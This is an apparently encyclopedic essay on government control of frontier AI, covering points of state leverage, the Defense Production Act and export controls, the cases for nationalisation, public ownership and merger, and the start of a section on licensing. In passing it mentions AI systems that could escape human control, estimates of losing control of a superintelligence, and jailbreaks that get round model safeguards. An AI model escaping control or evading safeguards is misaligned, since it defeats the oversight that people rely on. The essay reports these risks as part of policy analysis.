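# Government control of frontier AI: its justifications, its effect on the controlling state, and the responses of allies and rivals

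## What it means for a state to control frontier AI

Government control of frontier AI is the power of a state to decide how companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, who may use those models, and for what. It ranges from companies voluntarily letting officials test a model before release to governments owning the companies. Most of the debate concerns the United States, because American companies build most of the leading models and the US government has begun to apply old laws on war production and exports to them.

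A frontier model is one of the best general-purpose models of its day. Building one starts with training, in which a large cluster of specialised chips runs for a long time, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on text, code and other material. The weights fit in a set of computer files, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

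### Where a state can intervene

Chips are probably the easiest part of frontier AI to police. They are physical and expensive, and few companies design the best ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes large projects fairly visible to other states for now, though this could change. A government can ask who owns the chips, stop them from leaving the country, or decide who gets them. The United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips since 2022.

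A rule on training runs applies before the model exists. Typically, a developer planning a run above a set threshold of computing power would have to report it or wait for approval. The threshold is a rough proxy for danger, since models trained with the same computing power can differ a good deal in what they can do.

Once a model is trained, controlling it consists mostly of securing its weights, because a thief who copies them needs no further help from the developer. Security measures include hardened servers, background checks on staff, and limits on what researchers may publish or carry abroad. A government's power over release depends on how the model is released. An order to stop serving a model through an API can take effect the same day, but an objection to releasing open weights is useful only before they are published.

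Finally, a state can control who uses a model and what they may do with it, by requiring the API provider to refuse particular customers or tasks. A government can also press a company to permit more than the company would like, as in the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic in February 2026.

Convergence Analysis's *Soft Nationalization* (2024), a paper by a group that studies AI governance, catalogues measures for all of these points and for two more, the staff and the company itself. A selection, with precedents that the paper cites:

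| Point of control | A lighter measure | A heavier measure | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Registry of chips and large clusters | State ownership of major clusters | Existing US export controls, for limits on foreign access |
| Training runs | Disclosure of large runs | Ban above a threshold | US moratorium on gain-of-function research |
| Weights and research | Mandatory cybersecurity practices | Classification of research | Secrecy around stealth aircraft technology |
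| Release | Early access for inspectors | A state agency as sole distributor | Federal management of uranium |
| Users | List of major customers | Official approval of significant contracts | Licensing of arms exports |
| Permitted uses | Reports of misuse | Prohibition of some uses | The EU AI Act's list of banned practices |
| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory state employment | Travel limits in the Manhattan Project, a milder case |
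| The company | Government advisers in the leadership | Full acquisition | Conrail, the railway company, in 1976 |

### Degrees of control, and how ownership differs

The same point of control can affect a company very differently depending on how much force is behind the government's request. Voluntary testing is a weak form of control. A developer gives a government laboratory early access to a model so that officials can learn what it can do, but remains free to release it whatever they find.

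Procurement terms are a firmer form of control. A government that buys AI can write conditions into the contract, though the supplier can, in principle, refuse the sale. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that every Defense Department AI contract permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Such a term replaces the supplier's own list of forbidden uses with the limits set by law. This is a nuisance for a company with little government business, but a company with a lot of it may be hardly freer to refuse the term than to refuse a command.

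Licensing requires a developer to get permission before training or selling, where it could otherwise do both unless something forbade it. A drug company must similarly wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The requirement applies to everyone in the licensed category. A compulsory order is narrower and quicker. It requires a named company, or a class of companies, to do something particular, such as fill the government's order first or cut off certain customers. The last form of control is ownership, which can be a minority stake, a majority stake or the whole firm.

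A state's ownership of an AI developer and its control over that developer can vary separately. A state with a 10 per cent stake may have only some influence, while a state with one "golden share", a special share that carries a veto over major decisions, can block a merger despite owning almost nothing. In 2008 the American government placed its own people at the head of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which *Soft Nationalization* cites as a model for board seats and executive appointments at AI companies. American governments have other ways to get what they want from private firms, and they have typically avoided owning them, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes, for fear that ownership would reduce innovation and encourage cronyism.

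Convergence Analysis built its forecast on that observation. The paper uses "total nationalisation" for the familiar kind, in which the state takes full ownership and control. In soft nationalisation, companies stay in private hands, but the government adds one lever of control after another as national security concerns grow, until regulation becomes hard to distinguish from nationalisation. The paper sorts these levers into thirteen sets, covering management, daily operations, security and finance, but does not recommend any of them.

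The paper was partly a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted a single government-led programme like the Manhattan Project. Convergence Analysis thought such a project unlikely for three reasons. Policymakers would fear losing the benefits of private competition; the parent companies were worth more than a trillion dollars each and had integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of their business; and a combination of lesser measures would usually give the government what it wanted. Even in the most severe of the paper's three illustrative scenarios, set in 2035, the state buys out a biotechnology start-up whose model can design targeted viruses, while the general-purpose AI companies stay private.

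One reader of the paper commented that its reasons against full nationalisation treat AI as a normal technology, and that a government which really feared superintelligence would find a way round the legal and financial obstacles. A reply on behalf of the paper argued that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control, over cyber operations, weapons and China's access, for which ownership adds little. The disagreement depends on how alarmed officials become, and the paper gives no probabilities that could be used to judge which side was right. Its picture of gradual escalation also needs some correction, because in 2026 the American government turned to compulsory orders before Congress had enacted any licensing system for frontier models. The steps therefore need not come in order of severity.

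### The American legal instruments

An American president needs legal authority to direct an AI company, and the broadest candidate is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the act's three surviving parts. Title I lets the President require businesses to accept and prioritize federal contracts. Title III lets him pay for new capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including the power to gather information. President Biden used that power in 2023 to order developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, but the order has since been rescinded.

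Title I gives the government its strongest powers under the Defense Production Act, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between them. The government may require an AI company to serve the Pentagon before other customers. Agencies do this routinely in defence purchasing, and nobody seriously contests it. The government may also compel a company to accept a contract, and may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President thinks appropriate. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies in the pandemic. They have otherwise used it very little, and its limits remain untested.

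Whether these wider powers would hold up against an AI developer depends largely on whether the government is asking for something the developer already sells. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act unless Anthropic dropped its contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government could argue that it wants the same model, Claude, on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government is demanding a new product. The default regulation lets companies refuse orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, but that the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

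An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have a weaker legal basis, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could still argue that the Act's definition of services covers the development of critical technology, but courts are wary of agencies that find vast powers in vague statutes. During the 2015 and 2016 disputes over the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge refused one government request, although the law the FBI relied on gave it much less support. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a company's training choices count as speech under the First Amendment.

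The statute's scarcity requirement is also awkward to apply to a model. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. Steel in wartime fits that description, but a model's weights can serve one more customer without leaving less for anyone else. The chips that run the model, however, are scarce.

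The Defense Production Act (DPA) can influence a company even if no case reaches a judge. Defying a DPA order carries criminal penalties, so a company would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency stay. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth only needed the threat to be credible enough to change the company's behaviour. The state may therefore exercise much of its control without issuing an order.

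The DPA's main powers are also temporary, and were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of 2 August, would move the date to 11 December. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a stopgap law on 2 September that extends various expiring authorities, so the powers very probably run until 11 December. A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, though the President could meet the first condition by declaring a national emergency.

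Export controls require official permission before certain goods, software or knowledge pass to foreign countries or foreign nationals. They also apply inside the country through the "deemed export" rule, under which disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled design file in California, the law treats that as an export to India.

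The rule is fairly easy to apply to a file of weights, but applying it to people who only send questions to a model is newer and much harder to administer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, points out that a foreign employee may reach a controlled model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated agent that passes requests along, so checking the nationality of whoever logs in would not be enough. The guide was written after a June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, and it calls that order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

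Neither export controls nor the current DPA gives the President a clear power to seize a company. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

In April 1952, with the Korean War under way and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize and run most of the country's steel mills, without relying on any statute. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by six to three in *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). It held that no statute authorised the seizure, expressly or by implication, and that Truman's role as commander in chief did not authorise it either. It also noted that Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947, when it debated the Taft-Hartley Act on labour relations.

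Lawyers still argue such cases using the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, reproduced in the teaching collection Open Casebook. Presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's express or implied will. A president who seized an AI company today without new legislation could at best claim that Congress had been silent. Opponents would argue that Congress made its wishes plain when it let the requisition power lapse in 1953.

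Legislation would remove that objection, but the takings clause of the Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay just compensation for taking private property for public use. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February 2026. The Supreme Court remarked in the steel case that the losses from seizing a going business may be impossible to measure.

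The clause can also apply when the state takes nothing outright but regulates property so heavily that it loses its value. Courts then apply the test from the 1978 *Penn Central* case, weighing the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor, and the character of the government's action. The unsigned essay *The Nationalization of AI Labs* cautiously speculates that strict licensing, caps on computing or forced sharing of models could prompt claims under the clause if they destroyed the business.

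### Who holds frontier AI

As of October 2026, private American companies own most frontier AI. *Soft Nationalization* named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2024, and Elon Musk's xAI now belongs on the list. Their main competitors are Chinese. The paper cited an estimate by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that Chinese models were 18 months behind American ones, and another that Chinese chip development was 5 to 10 years behind. Both figures are at least two years old, and the field changes quickly, so they are better evidence of the gap in 2024 than of the gap today.

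Computing hardware was even more concentrated. The American chip designer Nvidia had about 80 per cent of the AI chip market in 2024, according to the paper, and a market value of $3 trillion.

Most other countries get frontier AI over a network from American companies' servers. Their firms build it into software development, sales systems and customer service, but can use it only as long as the provider and the US government allow. Some governments have responded by seeking "sovereign AI", meaning models, computing capacity and data that a country can use without another state's permission. Downloading an open-weight model meets only part of this aim, because the country still needs chips to run it, and according to 2024 figures about four in five of those chips came from a single American supplier.

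## The case for nationalisation

Two groups of writers want the American state to take over frontier AI, for different reasons. Writers on national security think that private companies cannot keep superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, away from foreign spies, and should not control it even if they could. Writers concerned with democracy think that a technology made from public resources and dangerous to the public should be under democratic control, and that the public should share in its profits. The two groups therefore want different institutions, with the security writers favouring a closed and guarded project and the democratic writers an open one.

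### The security argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He starts from the premise that superintelligence would be so powerful in war that a lead of a few months could be decisive, and that by the early 2030s it would probably have made the whole American arsenal obsolete. The rest of the argument depends on this premise, because few people would want the national security agencies to run a company whose models were merely very useful.

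His most practical complaint about private companies is that they cannot prevent the theft of their model weights. He thinks a company probably cannot hold out alone against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a sealed facility for handling secrets) and guarded data centres, some of which only the government can supply. He thinks security alone is almost enough to justify a government project.

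*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how vulnerable American frontier AI is to sabotage and theft. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a consultancy on AI and national security, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence officers and researchers at the leading laboratories. Their most concrete evidence concerns sabotage. Former special forces operators who toured a $2 billion data centre with them judged that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable it. The site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. On theft, a former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable model weights. According to the researcher, managers had left the flaws open for months. Harris and Harris conclude that China has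 almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory.

These claims are hard to weigh. The authors withhold most names and black out many passages, so an outsider cannot check the worst claims, and they acknowledge that security at most laboratories had improved somewhat since their earlier investigation. Some remedies are also cheap. They say a few hundred thousand dollars of work would block the attack on the data centre. A building standard could require that work without a change of ownership.

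Aschenbrenner also doubts that competing companies can slow down when they need to. Suppose the leading laboratory gets ambiguous safety test results and wants to delay its next training run by three months. The delay makes sense only if the other laboratories wait too, and each of them has commercial reasons to carry on. He thinks regulation would be too slow when the situation changes every week, and he wants one authority that can decide to give up part of the country's lead to work on safety. Harris and Harris add that a lead is worth nothing if a rival has already stolen the weights, so they put security before everything else.

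Aschenbrenner also thinks that a chief executive with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders restrain a government's use of nuclear weapons, and that nobody proposes to restrain it by giving nuclear weapons to several companies. These checks have lasted for centuries, he says, while the AI laboratories' special governance arrangements collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and reinstated him within days.

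### What the security advocates would build

The idea got official backing in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of intellectual work. The Commission's phrase specifies the program's goal and pace but not who would own the result.

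Aschenbrenner's proposal is more specific, and less drastic than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. He thinks literal nationalisation is possible, but expects a smoother process in which the leading laboratories agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts in a joint venture with the large cloud companies and the government. The venture would deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. He wants the Senate to confirm the main officials, because the original Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and even the Vice President. Companies would regain the civilian uses after the dangerous period, much as Boeing used its work on bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

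He also describes his main claim as a forecast that the government will take charge by 2027 or 2028 whether or not anyone likes it. He concludes that it should start early, before the secrets are stolen. The forecast is a reason to prepare for a takeover, but only the arguments about theft, racing and command could give a reason to want one.

Harris and Harris asked officials in dozens of departments and agencies who should own such a project, and settled on the Department of Energy, which already handles supercomputers, nuclear security and large infrastructure. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run frontier AI day to day. The project would therefore be a public-private partnership in which the companies kept doing the technical work and the department supervised security, the reliability of the AI systems and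 the chain of command.

The project would need new data centres on undeveloped land far from cities. Several teams have tentatively concluded that existing buildings could not be brought up to the necessary standard. Staff would have to account for their families and foreign travel, accept monitoring of their communications and hand over personal phones and laptops for inspection. Harris and Harris want a clearance process that is faster than the one for Top Secret access and draws on more information. They also want a much larger version of an existing scheme that lets national laboratories employ foreigners.

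The proposed chain of command follows the one used for nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve a major decision independently, and lower-ranking officers would have narrow authority to act in an emergency. Overseers would talk directly to the researchers, because government officials complained that company policy teams filter the information that reaches government. The project would also need a way to halt if its security failed or if the systems looked too hard to control.

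Private investors would keep paying for most of the project. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 per cent of federal discretionary spending by Harris and Harris's estimate. Investors would receive a share of the revenue from any model the project could sell safely, and the government would fund the security and oversight that investors have little reason to pay for.

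Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the state should centralise AI development, but she shows how it could do so without buying anything. The Defense Production Act's powers over contracts and allocation, read literally, would let the President direct computing capacity to a centralised project until nobody else had enough chips for a frontier training run. Lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice. She would also give the project a board with statutory power to refuse new training runs, and a standing option to abandon the race if the systems could not be made safe.

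None of these writers relies much on state ownership. They want the state to command and guard the work, but would mostly leave the shares with their current owners. In Convergence Analysis's terms, this is soft nationalisation with a merger added.

### The democratic argument

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a 2026 opinion article, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the wealth it produces should benefit humanity. The companies trained their models on the writing and art of tens of millions of people. This is a good reason to think that they owe the public something, but it does not show that they owe shares. Every textbook author draws on collective knowledge too, and the companies could pay what they owe through ordinary taxes or payments to copyright holders.

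The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, bases the case for nationalisation on the danger of AI. Ackerman cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and still works at the company. Outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, so they have to wonder whether the people inside are building something that could end the human race or exaggerating its power to sell shares. Ackerman thinks the present owners are unfit in either case, but the two cases call for different remedies. The state needs control if the danger is real, though it might get that through licensing. If the companies are exaggerating, that is a matter for prosecutors, and the state would have little reason to acquire them.

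In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman calls for the state to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without paying their owners. He calls this a question of sovereignty. The Act is poorly suited to this under current law because it no longer includes a power to seize property. Confiscation without payment would probably need a constitutional amendment, or a Supreme Court with a very different view of property.

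Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government should wait for the price of the two companies to fall and nationalise them if investors give up. They say OpenAI and Anthropic may prove worthless as investments while remaining valuable to the people who use their products. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models behave much alike, which pushes prices down, and competitors give away models that are only a few months behind.

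They would then split each company in two. Congress would oversee the research side as a national laboratory. Local or regional bodies would run the computing side like a water or electricity utility, with rules on how much of the fees could go into new infrastructure. The models would become open and transparent, and training runs would depend on their public costs and benefits. The new agencies would stop pursuing artificial general intelligence and build useful tools instead.

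A government would struggle to build both this institution and Aschenbrenner's. Schneier and Sanders describe models as a commodity that anyone can nearly match, which would leave little to guard. Aschenbrenner wants to keep secret a weapon that no one else has, and if he is right about the technology, an open public laboratory would give superintelligence to every hostile state. Harris and Harris try to combine secrecy with democratic accountability, through elected civilian leadership and an "offramp" that releases safe products to the market, but they leave most of the design as a list of questions.

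*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), a Vanderbilt paper, draws on both arguments without proposing a takeover. It disputes the idea that America must leave its largest technology companies alone to stay ahead of China. It proposes that the government build and run its own data centres and models alongside the private ones, and regulate the private industry rather like a public utility. It puts particular weight on staff, arguing that an agency that contracts everything out gradually loses the ability to judge what it is buying, and citing the failed launch of the Affordable Care Act website. Public engineers could build systems for public purposes and also tell a good private offer from a bad one.

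### The forms that public ownership could take

These proposals give the state quite different powers, but they are easy to confuse because people use the word "nationalise" for several of them.

| Form | What the state can decide | Who gets the profits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Everything, within the law | The public | The state must pay for the company and then run it |
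| Half of the shares | It can block decisions, but needs allies to force them | Public and private owners equally | The government gains from higher company profits |
| Small minority stake | Very little | Mostly private owners | The same interest in profits, with less power |
| Golden share | It can veto a fixed list of decisions | Private owners | It can stop things but cannot direct the work |
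| Public developer beside private ones | Everything about its own models | Private owners keep theirs | Its models may trail the frontier |

Senator Sanders's bill is the most developed proposal for a large public stake. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The Next Web (2026) described it as going further than anything Silicon Valley or the White House had proposed. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), a seven-member commission would hold the shares and vote them in the public interest. The President would nominate the members from a bipartisan list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them so that the public received its half of the AI business.

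The senator's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people. But the fund would hold shares rather than cash. To make these payments, either the companies would have to pay enormous dividends while still spending heavily on data centres, or the commission would have to sell shares every year and lose the voting rights attached to them.

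The most serious objection comes from Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), who share the senator's aims. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* argues that a public stake would give the government a reason to protect company profits. If the fund owned part of Nvidia, its managers would want the company to sell more chips at home and abroad as much as any private investor does. Nathan Sanders and Schneier cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies. Those stakes do not seem to have made the companies greener, and the two writers think dependence on oil has held back the government's own climate policy.

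The bill does address this by directing the commission to vote for the public interest and not simply for returns. But the annual payment would give voters a reason to prefer high profits, and a commissioner who voted to delay a lucrative model would be reducing everyone's payment. Nathan Sanders and Schneier also distrust AI executives' receptiveness, and suspect that the owners expect to recover the value of any shares they give up through friendlier policy. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman has called for a public wealth vehicle to spread the gains from AI, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signalled openness to similar arrangements.

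They would pursue the two goals separately. Taxes, for example on the energy data centres use, would share out the money. A public developer would influence the technology by offering a model that private companies had to match or beat on price, quality and conduct. Their example is Apertus, a language model that researchers at Swiss universities built on existing public supercomputers with properly licensed data. They admit that it does not seriously compete on performance with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A public model that lags well behind can still set an example on transparency and copyright, but it gives the government no control over the dangerous models at the frontier, so it does little to satisfy anyone who accepts the security argument.

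Two months later the same writers proposed full government ownership in the event of a crash. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because they object to the government sharing profits with private investors, and full ownership would leave no private investors.

A golden share is almost the opposite of the senator's fund. It brings in no money, so it gives the government no interest in profits, and it would cost little to acquire. The state could use it to veto a foreign takeover, a move abroad or the publication of weights. It would suit someone worried that a company might let a dangerous model out of the country. It would not protect against spies, because a veto does not secure servers, and it would not let the government order a company to do safety research.

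### What a purchase would cost

The senator's bill avoids a purchase price by taking the shares as tax, but opponents would very probably argue in court that such a tax is in effect a taking. If the government bought the companies instead, $1 trillion each is a reasonable round figure for the price. Schneier and Sanders note that OpenAI and Anthropic filed for stock market listings in June 2026 amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Buying both would cost about 40 per cent of annual federal revenue, which is roughly $5 trillion.

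A buyer of a whole company usually pays more than the market price. A 30 per cent premium would raise the bill to $2.6 trillion, or 52 per cent of a year's government revenue. The government would almost certainly borrow the money. At 4 per cent interest, a debt of $2 trillion costs $80 billion a year, or 1.6 per cent of revenue, which is affordable if unpleasant. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, repeats Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of national output at their peak, or about $100 billion a year today. A $2 trillion purchase would cost as much as twenty such peak years, and training models would be a further expense.

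These figures depend heavily on the date of purchase. A government that bought Anthropic at its February 2026 valuation might have paid well under half as much, and one that waited for the crash that Schneier and Sanders have in mind might pay very little. The government would also own something valuable, at least at first. It could recover much of the money by continuing to sell access at commercial prices, but most would be unrecoverable if it turned the companies into public laboratories that charged users only what the service costs.

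Buying two companies would not produce a single national project either, because Google, Meta and xAI would still be training models. If a half share in the largest AI companies is worth $7 trillion, as the senator's office estimates, buying them outright would cost around $14 trillion, or nearly three years of federal revenue. This is probably why the security advocates prefer contracts and joint ventures.

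### One project or several

Security advocates make separate cases for protecting the laboratories and for merging them, and the case for merging is weaker. The most careful examination of it is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note. The note compares a world with one Western project to a world with several, assuming heavy government involvement in both.

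Merging the laboratories into one project appears to improve security in two ways. Spies would have fewer separate systems to break into, and one large project can afford better defences than several small ones. But some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings rather than the number of projects, so a large enough project could be easier to penetrate than the laboratories it replaced. It would also be a more tempting target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it sooner and harder.

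Suppose, for illustration, that there are four laboratories and that each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights to a foreign state. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory loses its weights is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A merged project is safer if its own risk is below 34 per cent, even if that risk is twice that of any single laboratory. Merging raises the risk of theft only if it attracts a much more determined attack than better defences can withstand. Forethought does not know whether merging would raise the risk, and suspects that the answer depends on the thief. Smaller states and criminals would find a merged project harder to rob, but China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive, might well try harder.

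Forethought's stronger point is that the government could protect several laboratories, either by supplying the security itself or by requiring the companies to meet a high standard. In the online discussion of the paper, one defender of this position expected the government to manage very high security for two to five projects. Critics answered that each additional project increases the number of people who know the secrets. This is a fair worry, since Harris and Harris say that one expert can pass another an algorithmic secret worth months of work in a ten-minute conversation. But it supports a merger only if the merged project employs fewer people than the separate ones combined, and a crash programme with trillions of dollars might employ more.

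*America's Superintelligence Project* itself gives Forethought's position some support. Harris and Harris recommend that the National Security Agency work directly with all the frontier laboratories, and they say many of their measures are worth taking even without a national project. The RAND report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites on theft concluded that companies may need government assistance, which is much less than a takeover.

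The case for a merger looks better on racing, because a single Western project would have no Western competitor to beat. Forethought replies that teams inside a project can race one another, that regulation could restrain separate companies, and that competition does some good, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. It is much less clear whether a merger would slow the race with China, since China might merge its own laboratories in response.

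Aschenbrenner answers that regulators cannot keep up with a technology that changes weekly. This argument deserves more weight than Forethought gives it. Forethought concedes that good regulation is hard in such a young field, and lists this among the main ways its conclusion could be wrong. But the objection also applies to the government project Aschenbrenner proposes. Officials who cannot understand a warning sign in time to regulate a company may also be too slow to run one, and Aschenbrenner says he is not confident the government would be competent.

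Another argument for a merger, raised in the discussion of Forethought's paper, is that each project to build an AGI carries a separate risk of building one that escapes control, so fewer projects would mean less risk. This argument has the same form as the one about theft, and the same weakness. Laboratories that use similar methods would tend to fail together, so their risks are not fully separate, and a single project would still run the risk many times because it would build many models. Another commenter thought that centralisation would slow technical progress enormously. People who fear the technology would welcome that, but the Commission wanted a single programme in order to go faster.

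Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would make it easier for a small group to seize power. It is more confident that nobody should be sure either way. Its conclusion depends heavily on its estimate of the danger from AI itself. It puts the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. The specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed typically gave a chance of between 10 and 80 per cent that people would lose control of a superintelligence. Someone who believes the higher figures could accept Forethought's reasoning about power and still prefer a single project that is able to stop development.

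Aschenbrenner could also argue that a government merger of the laboratories is inevitable, but Forethought gives an economic reason to doubt this. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the market and both make money, so rising costs alone need not leave only one. Governments can also get what they want through defence contracts with several companies, as they do for aircraft.

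Some designs fall between a single project and several separate ones. A central body could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share the models with companies that adapt them and compete to sell them. Or several companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval before training anything significantly more capable. Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. This seems right on the available evidence. Security advocates therefore have a good argument for guarding every frontier laboratory to a government standard, but their argument for merging the laboratories is unproven.

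### Whether the researchers would stay

Critics of a government takeover say it would drive out the researchers who make the companies valuable, because they can resign even if the government acquires a company's shares, offices and files.

Nationalisation designed for security would deliberately exclude some researchers. A senior researcher at a leading laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at the frontier laboratories were born abroad, and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, strict vetting would remove a large part of the workforce. Harris and Harris accept that security trades off directly against depth of talent. Other researchers might leave rather than move from San Francisco to a guarded site in the middle of the country and hand over their phones.

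Harris and Harris reply that many of these researchers see their work as a calling and would put up with considerable discomfort rather than miss the most important project in history. Aschenbrenner expects much the same and describes joining as a duty. He and his former colleagues may well feel this way, but Harris and Harris only suspect it, and what people say about a hypothetical sacrifice is weak evidence of what they would do. Aschenbrenner also expects AI systems to be doing most of the research by the time it matters, which would make departures less harmful, but the project would need its human experts most in the years before that.

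Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers on civil service terms, and anyone dissatisfied could leave for a private laboratory, if any could still afford to pay more. This might work after a general crash, because there would be few better offers. It would work less well if only OpenAI and Anthropic had failed, since Google and Meta have other profitable businesses and could quickly hire the best people. Sitaraman and Pascal are more hopeful, and think the government could attract capable people who care about the mission and cost less. This is plausible for a public developer that does not need to lead the field.

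Pay is less of a problem for the joint venture that the security advocates prefer, because the companies would remain the employers. The problem of vetting is harder to avoid. Researchers who failed it would leave knowing the project's most valuable methods, and many of them could take jobs in other countries. Harris and Harris recognise that the government would have to decide what to do about these people and say that it has legal tools for this, but they redact the passage describing those tools.

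## The case for licensing by statute

Advocates of licensing would leave frontier AI companies in private hands but forbid them to train or release a dangerous model without official permission. The government would need a statute and an agency that understands the models well enough to judge which ones to refuse, but it would not have to buy the companies or persuade their researchers to work for the state.

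### Why permission should come first

The law usually lets a company sell a new product without prior approval, and makes the company pay if the product hurts someone. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, was an early account of why frontier AI might need more than this. It described three problems.

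Developers cannot fully foresee what a model will be able to do. Its overall performance improves fairly smoothly as they add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly (researchers dispute how real these jumps are). Customers then discover more abilities and get better answers by telling the model to reason step by step, connecting it to a search engine, or training it further on their own data. A developer can therefore release a model in good faith and learn months later that it can do something dangerous.

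Developers also cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once people are using it. Some users find jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Harm often depends on context the developer cannot see, since the same skill at writing copy serves both advertisers and propagandists.

The last problem is that nobody can withdraw a model once it has spread. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then trained LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to make an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. They took the imitation offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code for reproducing it stayed public.

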